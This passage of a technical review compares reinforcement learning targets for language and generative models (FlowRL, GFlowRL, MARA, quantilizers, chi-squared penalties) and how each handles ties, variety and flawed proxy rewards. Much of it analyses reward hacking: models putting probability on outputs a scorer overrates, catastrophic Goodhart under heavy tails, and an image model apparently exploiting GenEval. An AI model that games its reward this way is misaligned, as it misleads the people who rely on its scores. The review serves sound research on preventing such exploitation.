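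Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without clipping or division by length has the right target, and that clipping doesn't affect the target once the gaps are small. They acknowledge that dividing by length changes the inverse temperature from β to Lβ when all answers have length L, and that differences in length distort the target further. They consider the distortion mild because answers to the same question usually have similar lengths. But at L = 1,000, the effective inverse temperature is 8,000 instead of 8, and the gaps will probably never become small enough for clipping to stop.

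### Where GFlowRL's gains come from

The table compares versions of the two methods on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.48% |
| FlowRL without importance weights | 26.71% |
| FlowRL | 35.63% |
| FlowRL with random log Ẑ | 36.19% |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.02% |
| GFlowRL | 40.92% |

GFlowRL beat FlowRL by 5.3 points, and clipping accounts for 3.9 of them. Its 8.4-point lead over GRPO may also partly reflect differences in setup. The figures for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL are identical to those in the FlowRL paper, so Liu and colleagues appear to have copied them. FlowRL trained with 8 answers per question, while the listed setting for GFlowRL is 16. The two papers also used different sampling settings in their tests.

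GFlowRL led GRPO by more on the 32B model, scoring 50.42% against 38.34%, although GRPO's figure is again identical to the one in the FlowRL paper. The lead was much smaller on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. On the model with 30 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached 78.32% and GRPO 75.78%. On the one with 235 billion, they reached 83.35% and 82.40%, compared with 81.29% before training. FlowRL failed to converge on either of them.

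GFlowRL trained the largest model for only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, because computing power was limited. Its result is more impressive if accuracy was still rising, as Liu and colleagues report. But the two methods should be compared at the same step, since GRPO could have peaked before step 100. On the 2024 AIME problems, the difference of 0.41 points amounts to only two answers out of 480.

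The best controlled comparison is in programming. GFlowRL and DeepCoder, a model trained with an improved version of GRPO, started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and used the same training data and two-stage schedule. GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, after 400 steps, while DeepCoder reached 1936 after 600. With 16 attempts per problem, GFlowRL solved 108 of 408 problems that DeepCoder never solved, and DeepCoder solved only two that GFlowRL never solved.

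Greater variety may not explain this gap. One of the 108 problems needs only a division, a subtraction and a check for negative results, yet DeepCoder failed all 16 attempts and produced no executable code in the example shown. It more likely failed on this problem because it didn't finish its answers than because its attempts were too similar.

### Text that a model can write in any order

A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right, so many routes can lead to the same text. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on a few of these routes. A reward for the finished text doesn't distinguish between them, but training reinforces a route that happens to appear early, which makes it appear more often. The paper calls this trajectory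 locking, and proves that the variety of the solutions can't exceed the variety of the routes.

Their method, TraFL, has a target that multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete route by exp(βr(x)), so routes to the same text would keep their original proportions. But the exact probability of a route is too hard to compute. As a substitute, TraFL masks random tokens in the finished text and averages the log-probabilities that the model gives to the original tokens. This average depends only on the finished text, and so the loss doesn't depend on which route produced it. TraFL can therefore protect the variety of texts, but it doesn't directly prevent trajectory locking. Averaging over tokens also sharpens the target, as dividing by length does in FlowRL.

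Ahmadi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about Z, and keep a learned estimate because one based only on the current batch narrows as the samples do and gives no signal about answers outside the batch. This is a fair criticism of methods that set their target weights by comparing the answers in a batch. But a learned Z doesn't supply the missing answers either, because the policy still trains only on texts it has sampled.

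TraFL raised the share of problems solved within five attempts by 2.0 points on average across eight combinations of benchmark and text length. It was the only method tested that improved on the original model in all eight. The comparison with the two baselines is fairer on mathematics, where all three methods trained separately on the same two datasets, than on programming, where the baselines had much larger training sets than TraFL.

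### Grading variety with a language model

The main evidence for variety in FlowRL and GFlowRL comes from language models' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge model received 16 answers to each AIME problem. A score of 1 means at least 14 of them use essentially the same approach, 2 means 11 to 13 do, and 5 means no more than 3 do.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 1.11 for REINFORCE++, 1.23 for GRPO, 1.31 for PPO and 2.28 for FlowRL. With a different judge, Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. FlowRL scored higher than the reward maximizers each time, but it led by only about 0.4 points in the DISA experiments, versus 1.4 over GRPO in Liu and colleagues' ratings, so the scores are hard to compare across papers.

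These ratings also count wrong answers. FlowRL got more than three-quarters of its AIME attempts wrong with both Qwen models, so a higher score could partly reflect more varied mistakes. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a geometry problem on which GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while FlowRL found a cubic equation and solved it. But this example compares only one answer from each method, so it shows repetition within an answer rather than a lack of variety between answers.

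Ahmadi and colleagues used a more informative test, in which a judge compared TraFL's answers with the original model's and was told to ignore differences in wording. When the judge saw all the answers on LiveCodeBench, it preferred TraFL's set on 20.9% of problems and the original model's on 23.0%, with the rest tied. When it saw only the correct answers, it preferred TraFL's on 31.2% and the original model's on 19.3%. On MATH-500, it preferred TraFL's correct answers on 12.4% of problems and the original model's on 5.1%. TraFL therefore seems to find more distinct correct approaches on some problems, although the judge saw no difference on most mathematics problems.

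### How much is due to proportional sampling

On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL's lead over GRPO shrank slightly, from 4.7 points with one attempt per problem to 3.9 with 16, and its lead over PPO shrank from 2.3 to 1.8. If variety were the main reason for FlowRL's higher accuracy, more attempts should have widened these leads. The decline may be partly because the remaining problems are harder, but it suggests that FlowRL mostly made individual answers more reliable.

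Temperature gives another rough indication. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Zhu and colleagues used 0.6 in their main tests, so the model's outputs there didn't follow the distribution it was trained to match. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 23.0% to 18.2% before training, from 32.8% to 32.4% after GRPO, and from 35.4% to 34.6% after FlowRL. Accuracy fell slightly more after FlowRL than after GRPO, as we would expect from a more varied model, but far less than it did before training.

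The missing experiment is GRPO with a KL penalty as strong as FlowRL's and the same clipping, importance weights and number of answers per question. If this version of GRPO matched FlowRL, a proportional target could still be responsible for the improvement, because the penalty creates one, but the improvement would not require a flow network or an estimate of Z. If GRPO also matched FlowRL without the penalty, and with the other settings unchanged, the improvement would come from those training details instead.

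## What the target does to ties, small reward gaps and exploited peaks

A sampler that matches its target perfectly can still produce the same answer nearly every time, or mostly worthless answers, if the target gives those answers most of the probability. So even when training works, the rule that converts scores into probabilities affects how varied the samples are and how many of them are answers the scorer overrates.

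### Equally good outputs drift apart

When two outputs tie for the best score, every way of dividing probability between them gives the same expected return. Training still changes the division. Sinha and colleagues analyse a policy that has one parameter for each output and follows the exact gradient of the expected return, without sampling noise. For outputs i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they prove that

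rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Tied outputs have the same advantage, a, so the right side becomes a × (p_i − p_j). As long as the policy produces worse outputs, a is positive and the more common of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose two correct answers score 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the policy initially gives them probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at 92.5% and 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to 14:1. When the wrong answer reaches 0.1%, the ratio is 43:1.

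For ties, this divergence is much slower than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe. The shared advantage shrinks as the wrong answer disappears, so the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. By their equation, the drift stops if all outputs have the same score, because every advantage is then zero, although they state that it doesn't depend on unequal rewards. In that case, only sampling noise could still reduce variety.

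The abstract gives a different rule, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward under any optimization algorithm. Under that rule, the ratio between tied outputs would never drift. The rule is correct for the natural gradient, which changes each output's parameter by *a* instead of *p* × *a*. The drift between tied outputs therefore comes from combining the expected-return objective with the ordinary gradient, not from the objective alone.

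Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each score by the output's current probability. Training has to treat this divisor as a fixed number. Otherwise the objective would be the average of r(x)/p(x), which is just the sum of all the scores, and the policy couldn't change it. With the divisor fixed, the parameter for x changes at the rate

r(x) − p(x) × (sum of all scores)

The earlier outputs A, B and C have scores of 5, 4 and 1. If a policy starts by giving them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the rates are 4, −4 and 0, so A's probability rises and B's falls. All three rates are zero at 50%, 40% and 10%, which is the plain proportional target. An ordinary policy gradient can therefore reach this target without estimating flow.

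The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an output's probability from its share of a sampled group. This works only if outputs repeat. If 16 long answers all count as different, each has a share of 1/16, and dividing by that share treats them all alike. The designer therefore has to decide which answers count as the same outcome.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each trained language model found.

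| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the result on causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on the scaling. FlowRL has a proportional target but did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks, perhaps partly because that target includes the reference model.

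### A KL penalty preserves the reference model's imbalance

GX-Chen and colleagues examine the target of KL-penalized training, ref(x) × exp(βr(x)) / Z, by comparing two outputs. Z cancels, which leaves

p*(x)/p*(y) = [ref(x)/ref(y)] × exp(β × [r(x) − r(y)])

If x and y have the same score, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model generates one correct proof 15 times as often as another, that proof will still be 15 times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β. With a pass-or-fail verifier, all correct answers get the same score, so ties are normal in training on mathematics.

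A large β greatly magnifies small differences in score. At β = 1,000, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^100, or about 10^43. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the corresponding penalty weight, 0.001, as common. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed penalty, and many training recipes for reasoning models have none.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10^−43, and no user would ever see an output that unlikely.

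Unequal scores can offset an imbalance in the reference model, but only near one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good outputs. One scores 0.75, and the other scores 1 but is 6.7 times rarer under the reference model. The target gives them equal probability at β = 7.6. At β = 5 the common output is about twice as likely as the better one, and at β = 10 the better one is nearly twice as likely as the common one. At β = 100 the better one is about 10 billion times as likely.

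They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned the full reward. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The target explains why training didn't correct the original imbalance, but not why some runs settled on 2, since 1 is still more likely at the exact optimum. Those runs must have moved away from the target, either through the kind of drift that Sinha and colleagues describe or through sampling noise.

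### Changing the scores to make good outputs equally likely

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target by rescaling the scores. The designer sets a threshold for a good score. Among the good outputs in a batch, the method finds the one that is most likely under the reference model and calls it the anchor, z. Each good output x then receives the score

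r(z) + (1/β) × log [ref(z)/ref(x)]

while outputs below the threshold keep their original scores. The bonus for being rare exactly cancels ref(x) in the target, so every good output has the same weight, ref(z) × exp(βr(z)). For the two proofs that differ by a factor of 15, the rarer one's score rises from 1 to 1.27 at β = 10, and to only 1.003 at β = 1,000.

On the task with two answers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often without losing accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on open-ended prompts and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 before training, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of functionally distinct answers was 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO.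 But variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, was no higher than with GRPO, and it was lower for all the trained models than for the original.

In a drug design test, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method. The number of structurally separate groups of molecules rose in only one of the four comparisons, from 35 to 36. Sinha and colleagues report much larger gains on scoring tasks adapted from the same source, including an increase from 1 molecule to 1,478. But their REINVENT baseline seems to have been unusually weak. It found one molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT baseline needed about 1,400 to find 100 on the task of the same name and at the same threshold.

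MARA's equal weighting has a drawback if the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose 10 sound answers pass the threshold, along with 1,000 nonsensical strings that the scorer wrongly rates highly. The MARA target gives each of them the same probability, so nonsense makes up 99% of the passing outputs. The ordinary KL-penalized target would have excluded most of the nonsense because the reference model gives it low probability. Training toward the MARA target may still never discover these strings.

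### How much probability an exploit receives

In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues claim that the variety of a GFlowNet's samples "can be used for robustness to proxy misspecification." They assume that a more expensive evaluation follows, as in drug discovery, so only some of the samples need to be sound.

We can calculate how many will be. If E is a set of exploits, outputs that the proxy scores much higher than they deserve, a perfect sampler produces one of them with probability

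P(E) = (sum of R(x) over E) / Z

Both the number of exploits and their rewards matter. The table assumes 1,000 sound outputs that the proxy scores at 1 each, and worthless exploits that it scores at 10 each. The last three columns add a million poor outputs, which the proxy correctly scores at 0.01 each.

| Target | One exploit | 1,000 exploits | One exploit, poor outputs added | Sound | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
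| Proportional to r | 1% | 91% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| Proportional to r² | 9% | 99% | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| Proportional to r³ | 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Proportional to exp(r) | 89% | 99.99% | 2% | 0.3% | 98% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling from the plain target produces a single exploit only 1% of the time, while a maximizer always produces it, so the claim of robustness holds in this case. Cubing the score raises the exploit's share to half, and using an exponential of the score raises it to 89%. Early GFlowNet experiments often used powers between 3 and 10, and language models use the exponential form, so most practical targets give less protection than the plain target.

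The plain target also fails when an exploit has many variants. An exploit with 20 independent choices between two synonyms has more than a million versions. Sound answers have variants too, so the outcome depends on which set has the larger total reward.

The plain target gives so little probability to a single exploit because it spreads probability over every output with a positive score. With a million poor outputs, 91% of the probability goes to them, even though the proxy scores each one correctly. Raising the score to a higher power reduces the poor outputs' share but increases the exploit's. In this example, squaring the score gives 83% sound outputs, which is close to the best any power can achieve. A designer couldn't know this in advance, because the best power depends on how many exploits and poor outputs exist.

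With a reference model, the target also depends on how often that model would produce the exploit. Suppose all the exploits together have a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and they score 1 point more than everything else. The target gives them 0.002% of the probability at β = 10, 33% at β = 20 and 99.99% at β = 30. The number of variants no longer matters separately, because the one-in-a-billion probability already includes them all. At β = 1,000, a score advantage of 0.02 gives the exploits about a third of the probability.

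### Quantilizers limit every output by the same factor

Another way to limit optimization is to cap how much more likely any output can become than it was under a base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the outputs of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If the base distribution reflects how likely a person is to take each action, a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1% of what a person might do.

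A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so if costs are never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer selects an exploit that has a base probability of one in a billion with probability at most one in 10 million, however high the exploit's score. Under the exponential target, a high enough score can give any exploit most of the probability.

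The cap applies to good actions too. If an excellent solution has a base probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it on each attempt. Taylor proves that quantilization makes the best use of the allowed cost, but no method with this cap can reliably find rare solutions.

MIRI lists further weaknesses. The guarantee depends on the choice of base distribution, and quantilizers do badly in repeated games because the limits multiply across decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 successive decisions at q = 0.1, the limit on any complete sequence is 10^20 times its base probability, which rules out almost nothing. A language model would face the same problem if it quantilized each token separately instead of the finished answer.

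The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends the method's assumption that errors missing from the reward are rare in the teacher's own behaviour, which is when the cap works best. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make. This argument is less convincing if the base distribution is a language model trained on internet text, because a scorer may overlook exactly the mistakes that the model often makes.

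### Rare errors of enormous size

The effect of a flawed score also depends on how large its rare errors can be. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

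In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this idea to KL penalties. They write the proxy score as the true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. Such policies can be practically no better in true quality than the reference model, because they behave like it nearly all the time.

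To see why, suppose a policy copies the reference model except that it produces outputs scoring above t with probability 10/t. These outputs alone contribute at least 10 to the average score. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) × log [(10/t) / (chance that the reference model exceeds t)]

If that chance is 1/t³, the logarithm grows slowly as t increases while 10/t shrinks, so the KL divergence approaches zero. If the chance is e^−t, the logarithm grows about as fast as t, and the KL divergence stays near 10. The table also shows the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference model.

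| Scores above t | Share of outputs | KL, light tail (e^−t) | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The exponential target has the same problem if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model. The average of exp(βr(x)) is then infinite for every positive β, so Z is infinite and the target doesn't exist. A plain target, proportional to ref(x) × r(x) with positive scores, exists as long as the average score is finite. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its Z is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

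Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's average quality without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, since a scorer's errors often depend on what it is scoring.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and its scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same KL divergence, a policy could always give an answer from the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat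 model's ordinary answers. They therefore found no reason to expect this kind of failure with the reward models they tested, though a later reward model might be vulnerable to it.

A bounded score prevents this failure but not exploits. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are sound and another 1% fool a pass-or-fail verifier. As β grows, the target approaches an even split between the two groups, although no score exceeds 1.

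### Chi-squared penalties and plain proportional targets

The chi-squared divergence grows in the heavy-tailed example because it averages the ratio itself, π(x)/ref(x) − 1, over the policy's outputs, whereas KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend it as a penalty. They define a proxy as a score that is positively correlated with true quality under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until true quality falls below the base policy's. If c is the correlation, they prove that

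true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared)]

where the gains are relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations. Maximizing the right-hand side can't lead to reward hacking as long as the result is positive.

This penalty has an unexpected connection to proportional sampling. Suppose a policy maximizes its average score minus κ times the chi-squared divergence from a reference model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

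π(x) = ref(x) × [r(x) − λ] / (2κ)

for scores above λ and zero for the rest, where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential has become a straight line. For A, B and C with equal reference probabilities and κ = 5/3, λ is zero and the optimum is 50%, 40% and 10%, the same as the plain proportional target.

Plain proportional sampling also has an exact guarantee of its own. Let V(x) be the true quality of x. If the target is proportional to ref(x) × R(x), then

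average V under the target = average V under ref + Cov(R, V) / average R

where the covariance and the average of R are also taken under ref. This follows from writing the target's average as the average of R × V divided by the average of R. A positive correlation between R and V means a positive covariance, so a perfect sampler with a plain target can't do worse than its reference model. This form of the target can't cause reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

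Sharpening the target removes the guarantee, because the covariance then involves a power or exponential of the score instead of the score itself. In the earlier example with one exploit and a million poor outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95 when every output is equally likely. Picking at random gives a sound output 0.1% of the time. With the same proxy, sampling in proportion to the score raises this to 9%, and sampling in proportion to its square raises it to 83%. The sixth power brings it back down to 0.1%, and higher powers do worse than random picking.

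Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties in five simulated settings. In the language model test, a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one served as the proxy. True quality was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 after optimization without a penalty, 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties falls within the spread of the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

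What the penalty compared made a larger difference. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalizing differences in single actions gave slightly worse results than the base policy with either divergence. A policy could give slightly too little insulin each time and end up with dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing differences in the states the policy reached brought a clear improvement, again with both divergences. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that acts over many steps. Each result uses the best penalty weight for its method, judged by true quality, which a designer couldn't measure.

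### Sampling over several possible rewards

A possible reply to the arithmetic of exploits is that the sampler shouldn't trust a single reward. Suppose there are three equally plausible reward models. All give the 1,000 sound outputs a score of 1, but each has its own exploit, to which it gives 10 and the others give 0. With β = 1, the way of combining the models makes an enormous difference:

| Method | Probability of an exploit |
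|---|---|
| Pick a reward model at random, then sample from its target | 89% |
| Average the positive rewards, exp(r) | 89% |
| Average the raw scores, then take the exponential | 3% |
| Use the lowest of the three scores | 0.1% |

Picking one of the three models at random spreads the failures over three exploits but doesn't make them rarer. Averaging the raw scores works much better because an output needs high scores from all three models to keep a high weight. Even using the lowest score doesn't protect against an exploit that works on all three, which might exist if the models were trained on the same data. Averaging and using the lowest score also reject good outputs to which one model wrongly gives a low score.

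Listing every possible reward may be impractical when there are more than a few, but a GFlowNet could sample them instead. Bengio and colleagues point out that if R is a prior times a likelihood, the sampler draws from the Bayesian posterior. The prior is the plausibility of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. If each hypothesis describes what people might want, a sampler trained this way produces each description in proportion to its probability given the data.

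Variety is more useful among hypotheses than among outputs. A system could draw 100 hypotheses and refuse any action that is harmful under at least one of them. If a hypothesis under which an action is harmful has a posterior probability of 5%, the chance of missing it in 100 independent draws is 0.6%, whereas a search for the single most probable hypothesis might always miss it. The posterior is also the intended target rather than a proxy.

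But the system depends on its prior and likelihood. If no available hypothesis describes what people want, or the likelihood models their feedback incorrectly, even a perfect sampler will reproduce the mistake. The sampler must also match the posterior closely where probability is low, which is where trained samplers often have their largest errors. If it produces the 5% hypothesis only once in 10,000 draws, then 100 draws will miss it 99% of the time.

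## Experiments with imperfect rewards for molecules, images and text

To test whether proportional sampling protects against a flawed reward, researchers would have to train a proportional sampler and a maximizer on the same proxy reward, then compare their outputs on true quality or on an independent score that neither method used in training. Measuring variety isn't enough, because varied outputs can all share the same flaw.

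The comparison should also be made at equal proxy reward, because a method can look safer just by optimizing less. Suppose a sampler reaches a proxy score of 7 and a true quality of 6, while a maximizer reaches 9 and 4. The maximizer might also have had a true quality of 6 when its proxy score was 7. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured true quality with a large reward model and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As they optimized language models against a proxy, true quality first rose and then fell.

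Finally, the maximizer needs a well-tuned KL penalty. The penalty makes its target the reference model times an exponential of the score, so in theory it is already a proportional sampler. If the penalty is too weak, the experiment may show only the benefit of a lower β.

There appears to be no published experiment that meets all these conditions, though several meet some of them.

### Molecules and biological sequences

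In the 2021 molecule experiment, Bengio and colleagues compared the GFlowNet with PPO and with MARS, a Monte Carlo method for molecules, using the learned docking proxy as the reward. Among each method's 1,000 best molecules, the average similarity between pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, so the GFlowNet's molecules were the most varied. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 different molecular scaffolds with a proxy reward above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100. These results don't show how many of the scaffolds the proxy overrated.

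A second experiment came closer to measuring true quality, because the docking program itself scored each new batch. The experiment started with 2,000 molecules and added 200 per round. The GFlowNet's best molecules soon scored well above the starting set, while those from MARS stayed near it. But MARS is also a sampler, so the experiment doesn't show how a maximizer would have done.

*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compared a GFlowNet with DynaPPO, a reward maximizer based on PPO. The task was to design antimicrobial peptides over ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each. A classifier trained on data that the methods never saw scored the results. The best peptides scored 0.93 with the GFlowNet and 0.94 with DynaPPO, but pairs of the GFlowNet's peptides differed by 22 edits on average, compared with 12 for DynaPPO's. The GFlowNet produced more variety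 at similar quality, but this doesn't show that it avoided overrated peptides better than DynaPPO did.

Quality could be checked even more reliably in their DNA experiment, because laboratory measurements exist for every possible eight-letter string. After one round, the best strings had an average measured score of 0.84 with the GFlowNet and 0.58 with DynaPPO. A third method, which trains its proxy to give low scores to unfamiliar inputs, reached 0.74. This is good evidence that the GFlowNet's best strings were truly better, but variety doesn't seem to be the reason, since its strings were less varied than DynaPPO's (4.5 edits apart on average, against 5.2). The methods also differed in other ways besides sampling or maximizing. For example, the GFlowNet's reward included a bonus for candidates whose proxy scores were uncertain. Such a bonus makes sense when a laboratory will test the candidates,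 but it would be risky if they went straight to users.

Another approach is to remove a layer of proxies. *RGFN* (Koziarski, Rekesh and colleagues, 2024) assembles molecules through simulated chemical reactions. It was trained using a fast docking program instead of a learned proxy, because a learned proxy may be unreliable for molecules unlike its training data. The sampler can still exploit errors in the docking program.

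*SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem. This GFlowNet also builds molecules from reactions, and it penalises molecular size because the sampler would otherwise drift towards large molecules. Docking programs tend to favour these because they have more atoms that can touch the protein. This problem is separate from the path-counting error, and even a perfectly trained sampler would have it. The number of possible molecules makes the drift worse. If each extra building block allows 100 times as many molecules, and all molecules have the same reward, 99% of the target distribution consists of molecules of the largest allowed size.

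### Gradient-informed GFlowNets for images

Images suit this kind of test because several reward models exist, so researchers can train an image generator on one and evaluate it with the others. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, used three reward models but scored each generator only with the one it was trained on. They also measured variety and distance from the original model, but not true quality.

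Their method starts from detailed balance. If x is a noisy image and x′ the slightly cleaner image after one denoising step, taking the logarithm of the balance condition and differentiating with respect to x′ gives

∇ log P_F(x′ | x) = ∇ log P_B(x | x′) + ∇ log F(x′)

The flow F(x) disappears because it doesn't depend on x′. The advantage is that a reward model's gradient shows how each part of the image should change to raise the score, which is far more information than the score alone.

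The method's target is the pretrained model's probability times exp(βr(x)). Liu and colleagues include the pretrained model because a sampler trained on the reward alone might over-optimize it and stop producing natural-looking images. Their explanation implies that the protection comes from the pretrained model rather than from proportional sampling.

The table shows results for a reward model that rates how attractive an image is. Diversity is the variation among images in a batch, and FID measures how much the images differ from those of the original model.

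| Method | What it aims for | Reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO | Maximum reward | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| DRaFT-LV | Maximum reward, using its gradient | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| DAG-DB | exp(βr) | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| Residual DB | Pretrained model × exp(βr) | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| Gradient-informed GFlowNet | Pretrained model × exp(βr) | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

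DRaFT-LV lost most of its variety, but it reached a much higher reward, and its training loss had no KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints throughout training, their method kept more variety than the others at similar rewards. This comparison meets the condition of equal proxy reward, but it covers only variety.

The other two GFlowNets in the table show that a proportional target isn't enough to preserve diversity. DAG-DB reached rewards similar to those of the gradient-informed method but had only about half the diversity. Residual DB has the same target as the gradient-informed method but did worse on all three measures. These differences must come partly from how well each method trains.

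The images probably remained varied because training stopped after 200 updates, well before the model reached its target. Liu and colleagues tried values of β between 5,000 and 10,000 with this reward. Even at β = 5,000, a difference of 0.1 in score multiplies the ratio of two images' probabilities by e^500, or about 10^217, so a sampler that matched the target would put almost all its probability on images with scores very close to the best, unless the pretrained model strongly favoured others.

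### What the learned flow contributes

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many methods for fine-tuning image models solve nearly the same problem. Maximizers with a KL penalty and gradient-informed GFlowNets both aim for

∇ log p*(x) = ∇ log ref(x) + β∇V(x)

where p* is the target distribution over images at a given noise level, ref is the same distribution under the pretrained model, and V(x) is the soft value of the partly denoised image x. The main difference is how they estimate ∇V. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO try random changes and give more weight to those that lead to higher rewards. This is correct on average but noisy. Gradient-informed methods predict the finished image and use the reward's gradient there, which is less noisy but biased, especially early on, when the image is still mostly noise.

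Liu and colleagues intended a second network to correct this bias by learning the difference between the predicted gradient and the true gradient of the flow. Lee and colleagues found that the correction stayed negligible compared with the reward gradient throughout generation. They attribute this to the network getting most of its feedback from finished images, where the right correction is zero. Removing the network made training faster and left the trade-off between reward and variety essentially unchanged.

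In one comparison using VGG-Flow, a related method, keeping the network gave a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift but needed about twice the memory. Overall, the learned correction to the flow doesn't seem to explain the variety that Liu and colleagues observed. Without a working correction, the sampler isn't guaranteed to match its target.

Lee and colleagues also tested one of their models on independent rewards, although they trained it with a policy gradient method and a KL penalty rather than as a GFlowNet. The training reward was GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.97. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 0.289 to 0.316, but PickScore, a model of human preferences, fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Lee and colleagues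 suggest that GenEval gives higher scores to simple images that its detector can easily recognize. Whether the model appears to have exploited its reward therefore depends on the independent score used. They didn't have the baseline's trained model, so they couldn't compare the two on these scores, and they state that their improvements don't eliminate reward hacking.

### TMPO's group objective

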